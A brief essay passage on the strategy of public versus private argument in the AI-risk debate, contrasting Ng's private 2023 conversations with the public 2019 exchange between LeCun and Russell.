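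The choice of audience also depends on whether an argument is public or private. Ng's private conversations in 2023 could persuade only Ng, and he reported little of what people had told him. Anyone can still read the 2019 thread and judge LeCun's replies to Russell, including the points each left unanswered. For a proponent who doesn't know how likely LeCun is to change his mind, a written public exchange is a safer use of time than a private one, because it can inform other researchers even if LeCun is never persuaded. The same is true for LeCun when he argues with Bengio.
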